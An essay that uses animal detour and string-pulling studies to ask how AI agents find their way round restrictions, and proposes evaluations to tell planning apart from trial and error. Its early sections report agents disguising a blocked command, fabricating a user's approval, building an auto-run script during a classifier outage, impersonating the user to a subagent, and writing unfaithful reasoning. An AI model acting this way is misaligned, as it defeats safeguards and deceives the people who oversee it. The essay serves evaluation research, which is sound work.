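# Telling goal-directed circumvention from trial-and-error persistence in AI agents

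## The question and the rival explanations

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. The people who deploy agents restrict them with rules or technical blocks meant to prevent certain actions or outcomes. Agents sometimes get past these restrictions. When one does, it may have worked out a route to its goal, or it may have kept trying things until one worked, and the two can leave much the same record. Psychologists have faced this question about animals and infants for over a century and have designed experiments to tell the possibilities apart.

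In a simple case, an agent working on a program needs to run a version-control command, which saves and shares successive versions of code. A security check refuses any command that contains the name of the version-control tool, so the agent gets an error message, called a denial. The agent then stores the tool's name under a one-letter abbreviation and writes the same command with the abbreviation. The check looks only for the full name, so it lets the command through. This is circumvention because the agent has used a route that the restriction does not stop to reach an outcome that the restriction was meant to prevent. If the agent had asked the user to run the command, and the user had done so, that would have been a permitted reroute, which reaches the task's goal in a way the restriction allows.

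### How an agent runs

The model only produces text, which depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its context, all the text it receives as input. An ordinary program called the harness runs the model as an agent. The harness puts the user's request into the context, along with standing instructions and a list of tools such as a command line or a file editor. The model's reply can include a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs in a fixed format. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool call. The trajectory is the full record of actions, results and any reasoning the model wrote along the way.

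Denials can come from several places. The harness may refuse a call under a permission rule, or a classifier (a second model that screens actions) may flag it. The operating system may return an error because a file is read-only, or a remote server may reject a password. The model learns of these restrictions only through text in its context, so it can be hard to tell a temporary fault from a deliberate prohibition.

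The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent learns from a failed attempt only through its context. A new run starts without that knowledge unless the harness has saved notes. Models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. An agent can therefore vary its attempts without having a reason to.

### What the developers have reported

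The trick with the abbreviation is a real case, which Anthropic reported of its model Claude Mythos 5. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) sets it beside reports from two other developers. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI also reports a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, wrote of "excessive proactiveness" and suspected that training on long tasks had caused it. Its description is the loosest of the three, covering any unexpected decision the model makes when it meets a minor problem or an unclear instruction.

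Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that monitoring of the company's internal traffic caught Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the agent supplied a quotation of that approval which the user had never written. In another, a malfunctioning security check was blocking every version-control command, and the agent rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it. During an outage of the classifier that approves commands, a near-final version of the model wrote a script that would run anything added to a certain text file, then saved the method as a "skill", a file of instructions for later use. A further layer of screening stopped some of these attempts, including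 the rewritten command.

Such cases appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Because that rate includes completions in which the agent never met a restriction, it does not measure how likely an agent is to circumvent a restriction after receiving a denial. Anthropic had reported a similarly low rate for Claude Opus 5, whose attempts involved safety classifiers and network restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside the boundaries it has been given.

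Anthropic stresses that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. Lim and Neo make the same distinction between "overeagerness" and scheming or sabotage, in which a model pursues goals that diverge from the user's. This distinction is useful for sorting cases by the agent's goal, but it doesn't explain how the agent found its route to that goal.

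### Four ways to the same success

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program's tests pass. The tests need a software package that is missing from the machine, and the company runs a network filter to keep outside software off its computers. An invented trajectory follows.

1. The agent tries to download the package from its public address. The filter refuses, with the message that this address is not allowed.
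2. The agent tries the same download again and gets the same message.
3. The agent tries a mirror, another site that holds copies of the package. The filter refuses again, but now the message is that this type of file is not allowed.
4. The agent requests the mirror's copy in a plain-text encoding. The download goes through.
5. The agent converts the text back into a package and installs it, and the tests pass.

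Blind retrying, in which an agent repeats or varies its actions without using what earlier attempts showed, could produce this behavior. Models have seen many download commands in training and can generate variants for as long as the harness lets them. On this account, the fourth variant happened to get past the filter, and the new message at step 3 did not affect what the agent did next.

It could also be feedback-guided search, in which the agent varies its actions and keeps those that bring visible progress, without predicting their results. The message changed at step 3, which is a kind of progress, so the agent kept the mirror and varied something else.

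Another possible explanation is a learned routine, an action sequence that a familiar cue triggers because training rewarded it. If the model met many blocked downloads in training, and "retry, use a mirror, change the format" often worked, a blocked download might now be enough to trigger that sequence. Something similar has happened with login screens. Anthropic found that a small fraction of its training tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model the credentials it needed. Training on these tasks favoured runs in which the model guessed common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys for itself. The company then tested its models on login screens in environments that had not had this fault. All of its production models looked for credentials in every task, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more drastic hacks in about 20% of runs.

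Password guessing at every login screen doesn't prove that an agent is following a routine triggered by a cue, though it looks like one. Guessing "admin" takes little effort and sometimes works, so an agent that weighed its options might well start there too.

The remaining explanation is planning, in which the agent predicts the results of actions and uses those predictions to choose between them. It repeats the download once because network faults often clear up. After the second refusal, it suspects that the filter blocks by address and predicts that a mirror will get through. The mirror is refused too, but the new message shows a rule about file types, so the agent predicts that plain text will pass. A planner can make wrong predictions, so failed attempts are no evidence against planning.

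Feedback-guided search is a third possibility besides planning and blind trial and error, though people often frame the question as a choice between those two. For example, someone tuning an old radio doesn't know beforehand where the station is, but keeps turning the dial in whichever direction the noise clears. The turning serves a goal and stops when the music comes in. An evaluator therefore can't infer that an agent was blind from its lack of a plan, or that it planned from its use of feedback.

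More than one explanation can also apply to the same run. One of Anthropic's testing partners placed Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model sent code that fetched files from outside the sandbox when compiled. According to Anthropic, the model found that running code gave it access to extra information and then made use of that, and it did not seem to be probing for vulnerabilities. If this is right, the model discovered the route by acting, then exploited it knowing what it would gain.

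### What makes an action goal-directed

Animal learning theory defines goal-directed action without referring to plans. The definition uses two conditions that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out in 1990 for treating an animal's action as intentional. First, the animal must act because of what it knows the action will bring about. If a lever stops delivering food and the rat has had a chance to find this out, its pressing should change. Second, the action must depend on how much the animal wants the outcome now. A rat that has lost its appetite for the food should press less, and one that keeps pressing regardless is acting out of habit. This is the idea behind outcome devaluation experiments.

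In the download example, planners are not the only agents that can meet both conditions. A planner meets them if it predicts what the plain-text request will achieve and would drop the request if the user no longer needed the tests. A pure learned routine meets neither, because the blocked download alone triggers it. An agent that retries blindly might stop when the user cancels the task, and so respond to the value of the outcome, but it does not choose any attempt for its expected effect. An agent using feedback-guided search does not know what a new action will do when it first tries it. Once an action has brought progress, the agent repeats it because of that effect, and from then on its behaviour can meet both conditions without a plan. An agent can therefore be goal-directed without planning, so a test for goal-directedness is not necessarily a test for planning, or the reverse.

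Neither condition depends on harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 had wiped some users' home directories while running with full access and no sandbox. The model had mishandled the setting for a temporary directory, and OpenAI called it an honest mistake. This caused serious damage without any circumvention, whereas the agent in the compiler incident got past a boundary but altered nothing outside the test.

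Disobedience is also a separate matter, because an agent can act against an instruction it has received by planning, by habit or by accident. When Fable 5.1 disguised a routine command to get it past a broken security check, it defeated a safeguard that probably nobody had meant to apply to that command. Lim and Neo found that GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing file protections once a written project rule forbade it, while Kimi K3 continued. The rule made the same bypass an act of disobedience, but it did not show how any of the models had found the bypass.

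The question also does not depend on whether the agent is conscious. A satellite navigation system plans in the sense used above, because it compares routes by their predicted travel times before the driver sets off, yet hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

### Why success cannot decide

The underlying difficulty is that several different cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They contrast two ways of comparing minds. Success-testing looks mainly at whether the subject solves the problem, while signature-testing looks for the errors, biases and other patterns that a particular way of processing information produces.

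Most measurements of circumvention are success tests in this sense. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only, and a judge model decides whether it tried to make the file writable or write the content another way. This is the right way to measure how often agents circumvent restrictions, but an agent that planned how to get around the restriction would get the same mark as one that ran through a list of habitual commands.

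Agents, unlike crows, write down their reasoning, and this can be evidence of planning. In another of the Fable 5.1 cases, a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent had started) refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 wrote that an instruction placed in a new helper's opening prompt "may be treated as the user's instruction". It then started a new helper with a message written as if it came from the user. Because Fable 5.1 wrote down its prediction before acting, this is the best evidence of planning among these cases. Written reasoning is unusually informative, but it is still behaviour that needs explaining, because it may not match the process that produced the action. Anthropic found unfaithful reasoning slightly more common in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5. It also found that Mythos 5.1 could control what appeared in its reasoning more reliably than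 most earlier models could.

A control condition, a version of the test that changes one feature so that rival explanations predict different behaviour, can decide between the explanations. One obvious change is to close the route that worked. Suppose the filter in the download example now decodes every file and inspects its contents, and the agent's context includes a notice of this change. Without the notice, an agent of any kind might reasonably start with the old route. The table lists the behaviour to expect under each explanation and the countermeasure that would then make most sense.

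| Explanation | Behaviour after the notice | Sensible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retrying | Much the same mix of attempts as before, with repeats of ones that have already failed | Limit the number of attempts |
| Feedback-guided search | Perhaps the old route once, then variations on whatever last changed the message | Make all denials look alike |
| Learned routine | The old sequence again, including the plain-text step | Repair the training that rewarded it |
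| Planning | No disguised downloads, even of kinds never tried; a different sort of route, or a report that none is left | Close the whole class of routes, or change what the agent is willing to do |

The answer matters largely because it affects which countermeasures will work. After the login-screen finding, Anthropic audited its computer-use training tasks, judged that around half of them rewarded hacking or left room for it, and temporarily withdrew those from future runs. Withdrawing them is a good remedy if the agent is repeating a routine it learned in training, but it would do less about an agent that can work out a new route from a description of the filter.

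The prediction for learned routines is also the least certain in the table, because a model may have more than one routine. If training rewarded a dozen ways around a network filter, an agent that finds one closed can move to the next and look exactly like a planner. Evaluators seldom know what a model has met before, whereas a researcher who raises an animal in the laboratory has a rough idea of its experience. Even developers can overlook what training rewards. Anthropic discovered the faulty login tasks by manual review after training had begun, partly because it had vetted them with older models that were not capable enough to find the hacks. Closing a route is therefore most informative when the way around it depends on something the model is unlikely to have met in training, such as an invented tool with arbitrary rules.

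## Detours around a visible barrier

In the detour task, animal psychologists let an animal see food or a companion but block the straight path with a wire or glass barrier, so the animal has to move away from the goal to reach it. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, count at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species.

The earliest detour experiments date from the beginning of the twentieth century. Leonard Hobhouse tested dogs that could see their owner through a window and had to go round by the door of the house. Edward Thorndike put a wire or glass barrier between chickens or fish and the place they were trying to reach. Both took a successful detour as a sign of more than innate mechanisms, which alone would send the animal straight at the goal. This criterion is easy to meet, since an animal that blunders along a fence until it ends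 has also left the straight line.

About a decade later, Wolfgang Köhler, a psychologist who thought animals could grasp a problem as a whole, asked whether they work out a route before they move. He put chimpanzees, dogs and chickens in front of a wire fence with a reward behind it. The dogs and chimpanzees usually got round it, while the chickens often tried to go through the wire. Köhler deliberately chose simple problems. In *The Mentality of Apes* he points out that human adults rarely meet such simple problems for the first time, and that they find it hard to observe how they solve harder ones.

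### Köhler's criterion and Hull's account

Köhler distinguished real solutions from chance ones by the shape of the animal's path. He argued that an animal that has really solved the problem goes from the starting position to the reward in one continuous movement. An animal that succeeds by chance zigzags in front of the barrier, and its path becomes smooth only after it has strayed past the end of the barrier and can see the reward in the open.

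The behaviourist Clark Hull explained detours without assuming that the animal understands the problem. On his account, the animal has a tendency to take the direct path and a weaker tendency to take the indirect one. Each failed attempt weakens the direct tendency, and when it falls below the indirect one, the animal goes round the barrier. This process is closer to feedback-guided search than to blind retrying, and after enough rewarded trials the detour becomes a learned routine.

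If Hull is right, the first success should follow a series of bumps into the barrier, and improvement should be gradual. In many studies, animals did improve over repeated trials. Kabadayi and colleagues also cite cases that fit his account badly, in which animals improved abruptly after one success or did well from the start.

Hesitation is also a problem for Köhler's criterion. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look back and forth before choosing. During these pauses, cells in the hippocampus that normally mark the rat's location become active for places further along the possible paths. The rat seems to be comparing its options, yet Köhler would have counted the pause against it. The pauses also disappear with practice, so a smooth path may come from a rat that no longer needs to think about the maze. A smooth path is therefore good evidence only when the animal is new to the problem.

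### Ruling out practice and luck

For this reason, some researchers count only the first trial, before the animal can learn which movements work in that apparatus. Counting only first trials can change the result greatly. In the octopus version of the task, the animal sees a crab through a transparent wall, enters a corridor with opaque walls and must choose left or right at the far end. Octopuses succeeded in about three of every four trials, according to Kabadayi and colleagues. But in a 1964 experiment by the zoologist Martin Wells, only eight of 29 octopuses solved the problem on their first trial.

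An animal can still succeed by luck on a first trial. If there is only one fence, an animal that gives up and wanders off will eventually reach the end of it. Researchers can make lucky success less likely by offering several routes, only some of which lead to the goal.

The most thorough use of this control is with *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often approach them by roundabout paths. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested 624 laboratory-reared spiders once each. The spider began on a raised platform, where it could see two routes made of bent aluminium rod. A dead spider hung from a human hair at the end of one route, and the researchers jiggled it until the test spider turned towards it. To reach this lure, the test spider had to climb down from the platform and find the pole where the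 correct route began. In some arrangements it had to walk directly away from the lure, and in others it had to pass the wrong pole first.

The researchers tested six layouts, each with the lure at either end. In five of them, the position of the lure significantly affected which pole the spiders chose, and most choices were correct. In the sixth, too few spiders chose a pole to give a clear result. Many spiders chose neither route, and most of these wandered around the base of the apparatus before walking off. Difficult layouts seemed to make spiders more likely to choose neither route, but no more likely to choose the wrong one.

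Tarsitano and Jackson also looked for a simple rule behind the choices. They sorted the routes by whether they ran clockwise, led away from the lure or passed the wrong pole, and found that none of these features predicted how many spiders set out. They concluded that the spider probably uses no simple decision rule. This evidence is rather weak, because a rule for choosing between two routes need not affect how often a spider attempts either.

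### Hiding the goal

An animal can also get round a barrier by steering towards a goal it can still see, hear or smell. Some early experiments with chicks used their cagemates as the goal, so a chick that had wandered past the end of the barrier could follow their sound. Hiding the goal during the detour removes this guidance.

The octopus corridor has opaque walls for the same reason. *Short-Term Learning and Interocular Transfer in Detour Experiments with Octopuses* reports 1,071 trials. In 883 of them, the octopus completed a detour, correct or not, within five minutes. Octopuses that finished within 20 or 30 seconds rarely made a mistake, and errors became more common the longer the animal spent in the corridor. This suggests that the octopuses gradually forgot where the crab was. But an octopus might also keep to the correct side by following one wall, and a delay would give it more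 time to lose contact with that wall.

Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 spider species on an apparatus that stood in water, which these species avoid. Each spider looked from a tower at two boxes, one with prey and one without, and each box had its own walkway. After leaving the tower, the spider could no longer see the prey. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. In a later review, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence*, report a total of 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones. They add that the experimenters removed the lures during the detour and gave each spider a single trial, with no earlier experience of the apparatus. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* attributes the result to an action plan that the spider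 holds in working memory.

Tarsitano and Jackson also found that spiders on the wrong route gave up much more often than spiders on the correct one, even where neither group could see the lure. Almost half of those that had chosen wrongly turned back or jumped off at the top of the first pole. The researchers did not know how the spiders could tell the routes apart. The spiders may have compared what they saw with a memory of the route, or the apparatus may have contained a cue that nobody had noticed.

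### Opaque and transparent barriers

An animal that keeps bumping into a glass barrier may still know how to get round it. Cats, dogs, mice and chicks have done better in at least some experiments when the barrier was opaque, as human infants do at a certain age. Animals also find it easier to leave the direct path when the goal is further away. The usual explanation is that seeing a reward close by triggers a direct reach, which the animal has to suppress before it can use what it knows.

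The cylinder task tests this. An animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through one of its open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube of the same shape and counts how often the animal reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. Since the animal has already learned the detour, researchers usually attribute the errors to poor inhibition. A study of 29 mammal and seven bird species found that great apes did best and that species with larger brains tended to score higher. But ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws later matched the apes despite having far smaller brains, while parrots did poorly despite having about as many neurons in the relevant part of the brain as those three species.

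The task may not measure inhibition alone. Transparent objects are rare in nature, and an animal that has never encountered one may not know that it cannot reach through it. The animal must also recognise that the solution it learned on the opaque tube applies to the clear one. Experiments on marmosets with a similar box suggest these abilities are separate. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, failed with the transparent box but recovered after long training on an opaque one. Monkeys with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned to use the opaque box but could not transfer the skill to the transparent one.

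The comparison helps in choosing between rival explanations mainly by showing how failures can be misread. Repeated attempts on the direct path look like blind retrying, but an animal can make them even when it knows the way round, because it has not yet managed to stop reaching.

### Robots in a test built for chicks

The most serious problem for the detour task as a test of planning comes from an experiment that combined several of these controls. In *Object and spatial representations in detour problems by chicks*, Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) raised each chick alone with a small red cylinder, which it came to treat as a companion. At two days old, each chick went into a corridor with a small barred window at one end, through which it could see an identical cylinder half a metre away. To get closer, it had to turn its back on the window and leave through an opening on the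 left or right, halfway along the corridor. Outside each opening, it could enter a compartment on the side towards the cylinder or one on the side away from it. It could not see the cylinder from there, and the cylinder made no sound.

Five of the 25 chicks never left the corridor. Of the other 20, 18 chose a compartment on the correct side on their only trial. In a second experiment, the chicks could reach the cylinder and had six trials each. Ten left the corridor on the first trial, and nine of them chose correctly. The group became faster in later trials. Regolin and colleagues suggest that this was because the chicks were getting over their fear of a strange place, since they had little left to learn about the route. The researchers concluded that a chick keeps some representation of a goal it can no longer see.

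They also conceded that a chick could choose correctly by following the very simple rule of turning the same way again. A chick walking back from the window faces away from the cylinder. One right turn takes it out of the corridor, and a second points it towards the cylinder.

Roboticists later repeated the test with simulated robots whose control systems could not represent the goal's position. They bred the robots over many generations, favouring those that explored well and made successful detours. Each robot detected the goal behind the barrier, turned away from it and chose among four compartments, two of which were correct. Kabadayi and colleagues report that 22 of the 24 robots (92%) chose a correct one, compared with 90% for the chicks. Random choice would give about 50%.

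*A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes* attributes the robots' success to simple tendencies, such as exploring, moving towards a target and following an obstacle until the target is out of sight. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* describes how this can work in a related task, where beacons in a corridor indicate which way to turn at two later junctions. The robot has no memory and cannot see the beacons from the junctions. While the beacons are visible, it moves towards the left or right side of the corridor, depending on what they indicate. It then stays on that side, so its position preserves the information from the beacons and determines which way it turns at each junction.

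A robot's use of memory does not show that its detour is goal-directed either. Miglino, Denaro and colleagues (1998), in *Detour Behavior in Evolving Robots*, found that robots with memory units made better detours than robots without them, but the memory did not have to represent where the target was. The units supplied a changing internal signal, which kept the robot behaving appropriately when its sensors detected nothing.

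The effect on the inference from success to planning is easy to express in terms of odds:

odds of planning after the test = odds before the test × (chance of success by planning ÷ chance of success by a simple rule)

Suppose a chick that planned would succeed 90% of the time, about as often as the real chicks did, and a chick following a simple rule would succeed 92% of the time. The fraction is then 0.98, so the result barely changes the odds. Testing more chicks would not help, because planning and the rule lead to success about equally often in this test.

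### How defenders of planning reply

Kabadayi and colleagues reply that the robots show only that a chick could succeed without representing the goal, and *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes* makes the same point. They are right, but this leaves planning possible without giving any evidence for it.

Another reply is that the robots had no practice in the test itself but inherited their rule from ancestors selected over generations for making detours. Cross and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three kinds of creature. A Darwinian creature has solutions that natural selection found by trial and error, a Skinnerian creature finds its own by trial and error during its life, and a Popperian creature tries out solutions internally before it acts. The robots are Darwinian. Cross and colleagues regard *Portia* as Popperian, although they also think that its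 skill at detours is innate. They think evolution gave the spider a general ability to plan, and their evidence is that it adjusts to the details of each new situation.

The best test of that flexibility is whether a spider takes a detour only when it needs one. Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), again put spiders on a tower surrounded by water. A long walkway always led round to a display box. In half of the trials with prey, a causeway also provided a dry, direct path to the box. The spider could see all this from the tower, but lost sight of the box's contents once it climbed down. In control trials, the box held pieces of dead leaf instead of prey. Each spider had one trial.

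| Contents of the box | Causeway | Went straight ahead | Took the walkway | Left by the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The spiders took the detour mainly when there was no direct path, and never to reach leaves. Turning the same way twice, a rule the chicks could have used, would not produce this pattern. Cross and Jackson also made Köhler's criterion measurable by counting a choice only if the spider approached it directly. Among other things, the spider could not go more than 20 millimetres past the start of the walkway and then double back.

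The data are messier than the conclusion suggests. With the causeway gone, 22 of the 60 spiders that headed for the prey still went to the water's edge, and only 12 of the 38 that chose the walkway reached the other end without doubling back. The scoring rule excluded roundabout approaches, so the counts don't show how common these were.

Critics such as Louise Barrett think the spider may solve the problem step by step, relying largely on visual scanning. Cross and Jackson reject this as inconsistent with the rest of the evidence on *Portia*. The two views may differ less than they seem to. If the spider traces a walkway with its eyes and finds out where it leads before stepping onto it, it is choosing an action by its predicted result, however simple the scanning is. The experiment makes a good case for planning in this modest sense, but it doesn't show that the spider has a mental map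 of the whole route.

### Warning signs on the barrier

In the causeway experiment, the spiders could see beforehand that the direct path was missing. In an ordinary detour task, an animal may not notice the barrier until it bumps into it, so poor performance could mean only that it didn't see the barrier. Earlier experiments had suggested that whether an animal notices a barrier depends on its species. Chickens did worse with vertical bars than with horizontal ones, and herring gulls did the reverse, perhaps because vertical obstacles matter more to birds that fly well.

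Anneleen Dewulf and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in chickens, quails, herring gulls and canaries, in a registered study, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before any data existed. They changed the markings on a see-through barrier to match obstacles that each species might meet in its natural environment. If the birds had trouble detecting the barrier, these "stop signals" should have helped. In an evaluation of the study, *What is the role of sensory perception in cognitive task performance*, Lukas (2025) reports that the markings did not improve performance. Some species did get better over repeated trials. In about a third of all trials, the bird never entered the zone in front of the barrier where the researchers measured persistence, so many birds were not struggling against the barrier.

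Lukas also questioned the improvement because some birds stopped taking part. If slower birds were more likely to drop out, the average time would fall even if no bird became faster. The same can happen when an evaluator compares an agent's later attempts with its earlier ones, because the later figures leave out runs in which the agent gave up.

Marking a barrier is like announcing a restriction to an agent, for example in its instructions. The bird study suggests that making a restriction easier to notice may change little if noticing it wasn't the problem. But we can't predict from it how an agent will respond to an announcement, because a sentence can specify exactly which action will fail, while stripes on a fence only make the fence easier to see.

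### A detour task for agents

Suppose an agent must put a report into a company's archive using an invented file system. A command called "publish" sends a file directly to the archive. Four other commands move files between stores, and the manual explains where each one sends a file. Two of them start a chain of steps that ends in the archive, and the other two start chains that end elsewhere. The evaluator can leave "publish" working or block it.

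Whether a detour is allowed depends on why the direct route is blocked. Using the other commands is a permitted reroute if "publish" is out of order, but it is circumvention if someone has disabled "publish" to keep files out of the archive. An evaluator can therefore run the same layout under both conditions and compare how the agent finds its route.

A first trial means the first denial in a new run, with no saved notes from earlier runs. Even with invented commands, a general habit of trying alternatives will carry over from training, so the trial and error may have taken place before the test began, as in the breeding of the robots. A hundred runs of one model share the same weights, so they are more like a hundred first trials by a single animal that forgets each one than first trials by a hundred animals. They can show how consistently that model behaves, but they provide little evidence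 about other models.

To score the path, the evaluator starts at the first denial and sorts each later action into one of four groups: repeats of the blocked command, commands that lead elsewhere, steps along a working chain, and reading. Reading the manual is like the spider's scanning from the tower and should not count as a zigzag. One repeat of "publish" is also reasonable. The evaluator needs to set any further limits before seeing results, as Cross and Jackson did with their 20 millimetres. It also helps to record the agent's first choice of command separately from its success, because an agent can choose well and then make a mistake halfway along the chain.

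An agent's task stays in its context throughout the run, so the evaluator cannot make the agent lose sight of the goal, as a chick does, but can hide its progress. If every command returns the same neutral message until the file reaches the archive, an agent that relies on feedback has nothing to guide its search, while one that has worked out the chain of steps from the manual can still continue.

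Finally, the evaluator varies what the agent knows in advance. In one condition "publish" works. In the other two it is blocked, and the agent learns of the fault either from the manual or from the error. The manual's notice should only describe the fault, not forbid anything, because a prohibition can itself change behaviour, as the project rule did in Lim and Neo's test.

| Explanation | Block announced in the manual | Block discovered through an error | First choice among the four commands |
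|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retrying | Tries "publish" about as often as without the notice | Repeats and variations, including ones that have already failed | No preference for the two that work |
| Feedback-guided search | Tries "publish" early, then varies | Switches commands, but the identical messages give it nothing to build on | No preference until a file arrives |
| Learned routine | Tries "publish" first if the error is what triggers the routine | A smooth run through familiar workarounds | Whichever command most resembles one from training |
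| Planning | Skips "publish" and starts a working chain | Perhaps one repeat, some reading, then a working chain | Usually one of the two that work |

The announced condition distinguishes planning from a routine triggered by an error. Both can produce a smooth path after a denial, so path scoring cannot tell them apart. The condition fails if the agent overlooks the notice, which the evaluator can check in separate runs by asking the agent which commands will work. An agent that answers correctly but still tries "publish" first is much like an animal that knows the way around the glass but still reaches for it.

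The robot example also points to an easy check. Before crediting an agent with planning, the evaluator can run a few simple scripts on the same task. One might try "publish" and then the other commands in a fixed order. Another might pick the command whose manual entry contains the word "archive". If the second script does as well as the agent, the manual makes the answer too obvious, and the evaluator should rewrite it so that "archive" also appears in the entries for commands that lead elsewhere.

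## Pulling a string when the reward cannot be seen moving

Hiding an agent's progress, as in the archive task, has a close counterpart in research on birds. In the string-pulling task, food hangs from a perch on a string, out of a bird's reach. The bird has to pull up some string with its beak, step on it to keep the food from dropping back, and repeat until it can reach the food. Jacobs (2017), in *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids*, counts more than 200 studies of the task on over 170 species.

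Many birds are bad at pulling up food that hangs from a string. Only 6% of goldfinches and 35% of siskins solved the task within an hour of first seeing it. But some crows, ravens and parrots get the food within seconds, with no training. This seemed too fast for trial and error, so researchers credited the birds with insight, meaning that a bird imagines what pulling the string and stepping on it will do before it acts.

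Only insight in the stronger sense above amounts to planning. Some of the definitions collected in *The irreconcilability of insight* require only a solution without evident trial and error, and by that standard a quick success is insight whatever produced it.

### The feedback loop

In the rival account, the bird doesn't have to predict what its actions will do. A bird that tugs at the string out of curiosity sees the food come closer, and if it then steps on the string, it sees the food stay there. Seeing this progress rewards each action, so the bird repeats it. This feedback-guided search can be fast enough to look planned.

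One difficulty for this account is that goldfinches can also learn from rewards, so they should do as well on the task as crows. *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* (Taylor, Medina and colleagues, 2010) suggests that birds with larger associative brain areas connect an action with its effect more quickly. This would explain the difference, but the researchers had not tested it.

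A bird that can't see the food approaching should keep pulling the string if it is following a plan, but falter if it relies on seeing the food move closer with each pull.

### A hole in the board

Taylor and colleagues tested this with 12 wild New Caledonian crows. They hung meat on a 40-centimetre string through a three-centimetre-wide hole in a plywood board. A crow could see the meat only from directly above the hole. Pulling the string brought the meat straight towards the crow, which made the meat's movement hard to judge.

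Four crows first had ten trials with an ordinary string. Three got the meat on the first trial, and two of those did nothing to the string except pull it and step on it. Once the crows had first managed a pull followed by a step, they stepped on the string after 96% of their pulls as a group. With the board in place, this fell to 56%, and they made ten times as many errors. All four still got the meat at least twice in ten trials.

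Four other crows had no experience of string-pulling before they faced the board. One solved the problem on its fifth trial, after 40 pulls in that trial alone, and then improved gradually. Another pulled the string 188 times but never stepped on it.

The last four crows were also new to string-pulling, but had a mirror beside the board that showed the meat from the side. Two of them solved the problem, each in six of ten trials, and were about as efficient as the experienced crows. The mirror was a useful control because the board might have made the task harder in ways unrelated to feedback, such as by giving the crows an awkward place to stand. It restored only the view and left the board in place.

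Two successful crows out of four is hardly different from one out of four, though, and one of the successful mirror crows had its back to the mirror in two of its six successes. Even the experienced crows' decline could not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, because the lowest probability the researchers' one-sided test can give with four birds is 1/16, or 0.0625, when all four get worse.

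The errors are more informative than the totals. The experienced crows' most common mistake, about a third of their errors, was to pull the string, step on it correctly and then stop. This is easier to explain if the birds continued only while the meat seemed to approach than if they expected to need several rounds of pulling. The successful mirror crows never made this mistake.

### Strings that lead nowhere

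In 2012 the same group offered crows two ropes on a flat surface, each with meat at the far end. One rope had a visible ten-centimetre gap. The ropes were slack, so the first pulls on the connected one did not move the meat. The crows showed no significant preference for the connected rope, while humans given the task succeeded. In the Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012), Alex Taylor, who led the study, concluded that the birds react in the moment to the effects of their actions.

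A failure to plan and a failure to understand connection are mixed together here. A crow that chooses the broken rope did not understand, or did not notice, that the meat has to be attached, but it may still be able to plan. The 2010 experiment had already suggested that these crows had a poor grasp of connection. When two strings crossed, so that the baited one began on the far side, they did no better than chance. With patterned strings, they usually chose the one directly above the meat.

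The other failure is more relevant to planning. Only one of the crows ever got the meat. The others had no clear preference for the broken rope, so they must sometimes have taken hold of the good one and given up before the meat moved. Most of them also stopped taking part after some trials, according to Jacobs.

In *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, Bastos, Wood and Taylor (2021) asked whether crows had failed because they had never felt or seen a string bring anything closer. They gave seven kea, a New Zealand parrot, 20 choices between a continuous string and a broken one. None did better than chance. The birds then practised on a hanging string, which most mastered within a trial or two, and repeated the first test. They still performed at chance, choosing correctly between 9 and 13 times out of 20.

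Bastos and colleagues take this as evidence against mental simulation and against the idea that experience of feedback is enough. The first conclusion goes a little too far, because the result shows that kea don't foresee which string will work but doesn't show whether they would plan well with a mechanism they understood. Some kea in an earlier study could tell connected wooden boards from unconnected ones. Unlike the crows, the kea kept pulling without seeing progress. In the first test, they dragged the string all the way out in 80% of trials, including many with the wrong string, perhaps because they enjoyed playing with it. Persistence without feedback therefore isn't evidence of a plan either.

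Feedback better explains why the kea switched strings, since they discovered their mistakes by pulling. In the second test, 27 of their 28 attempted switches were from the wrong string to the right one.

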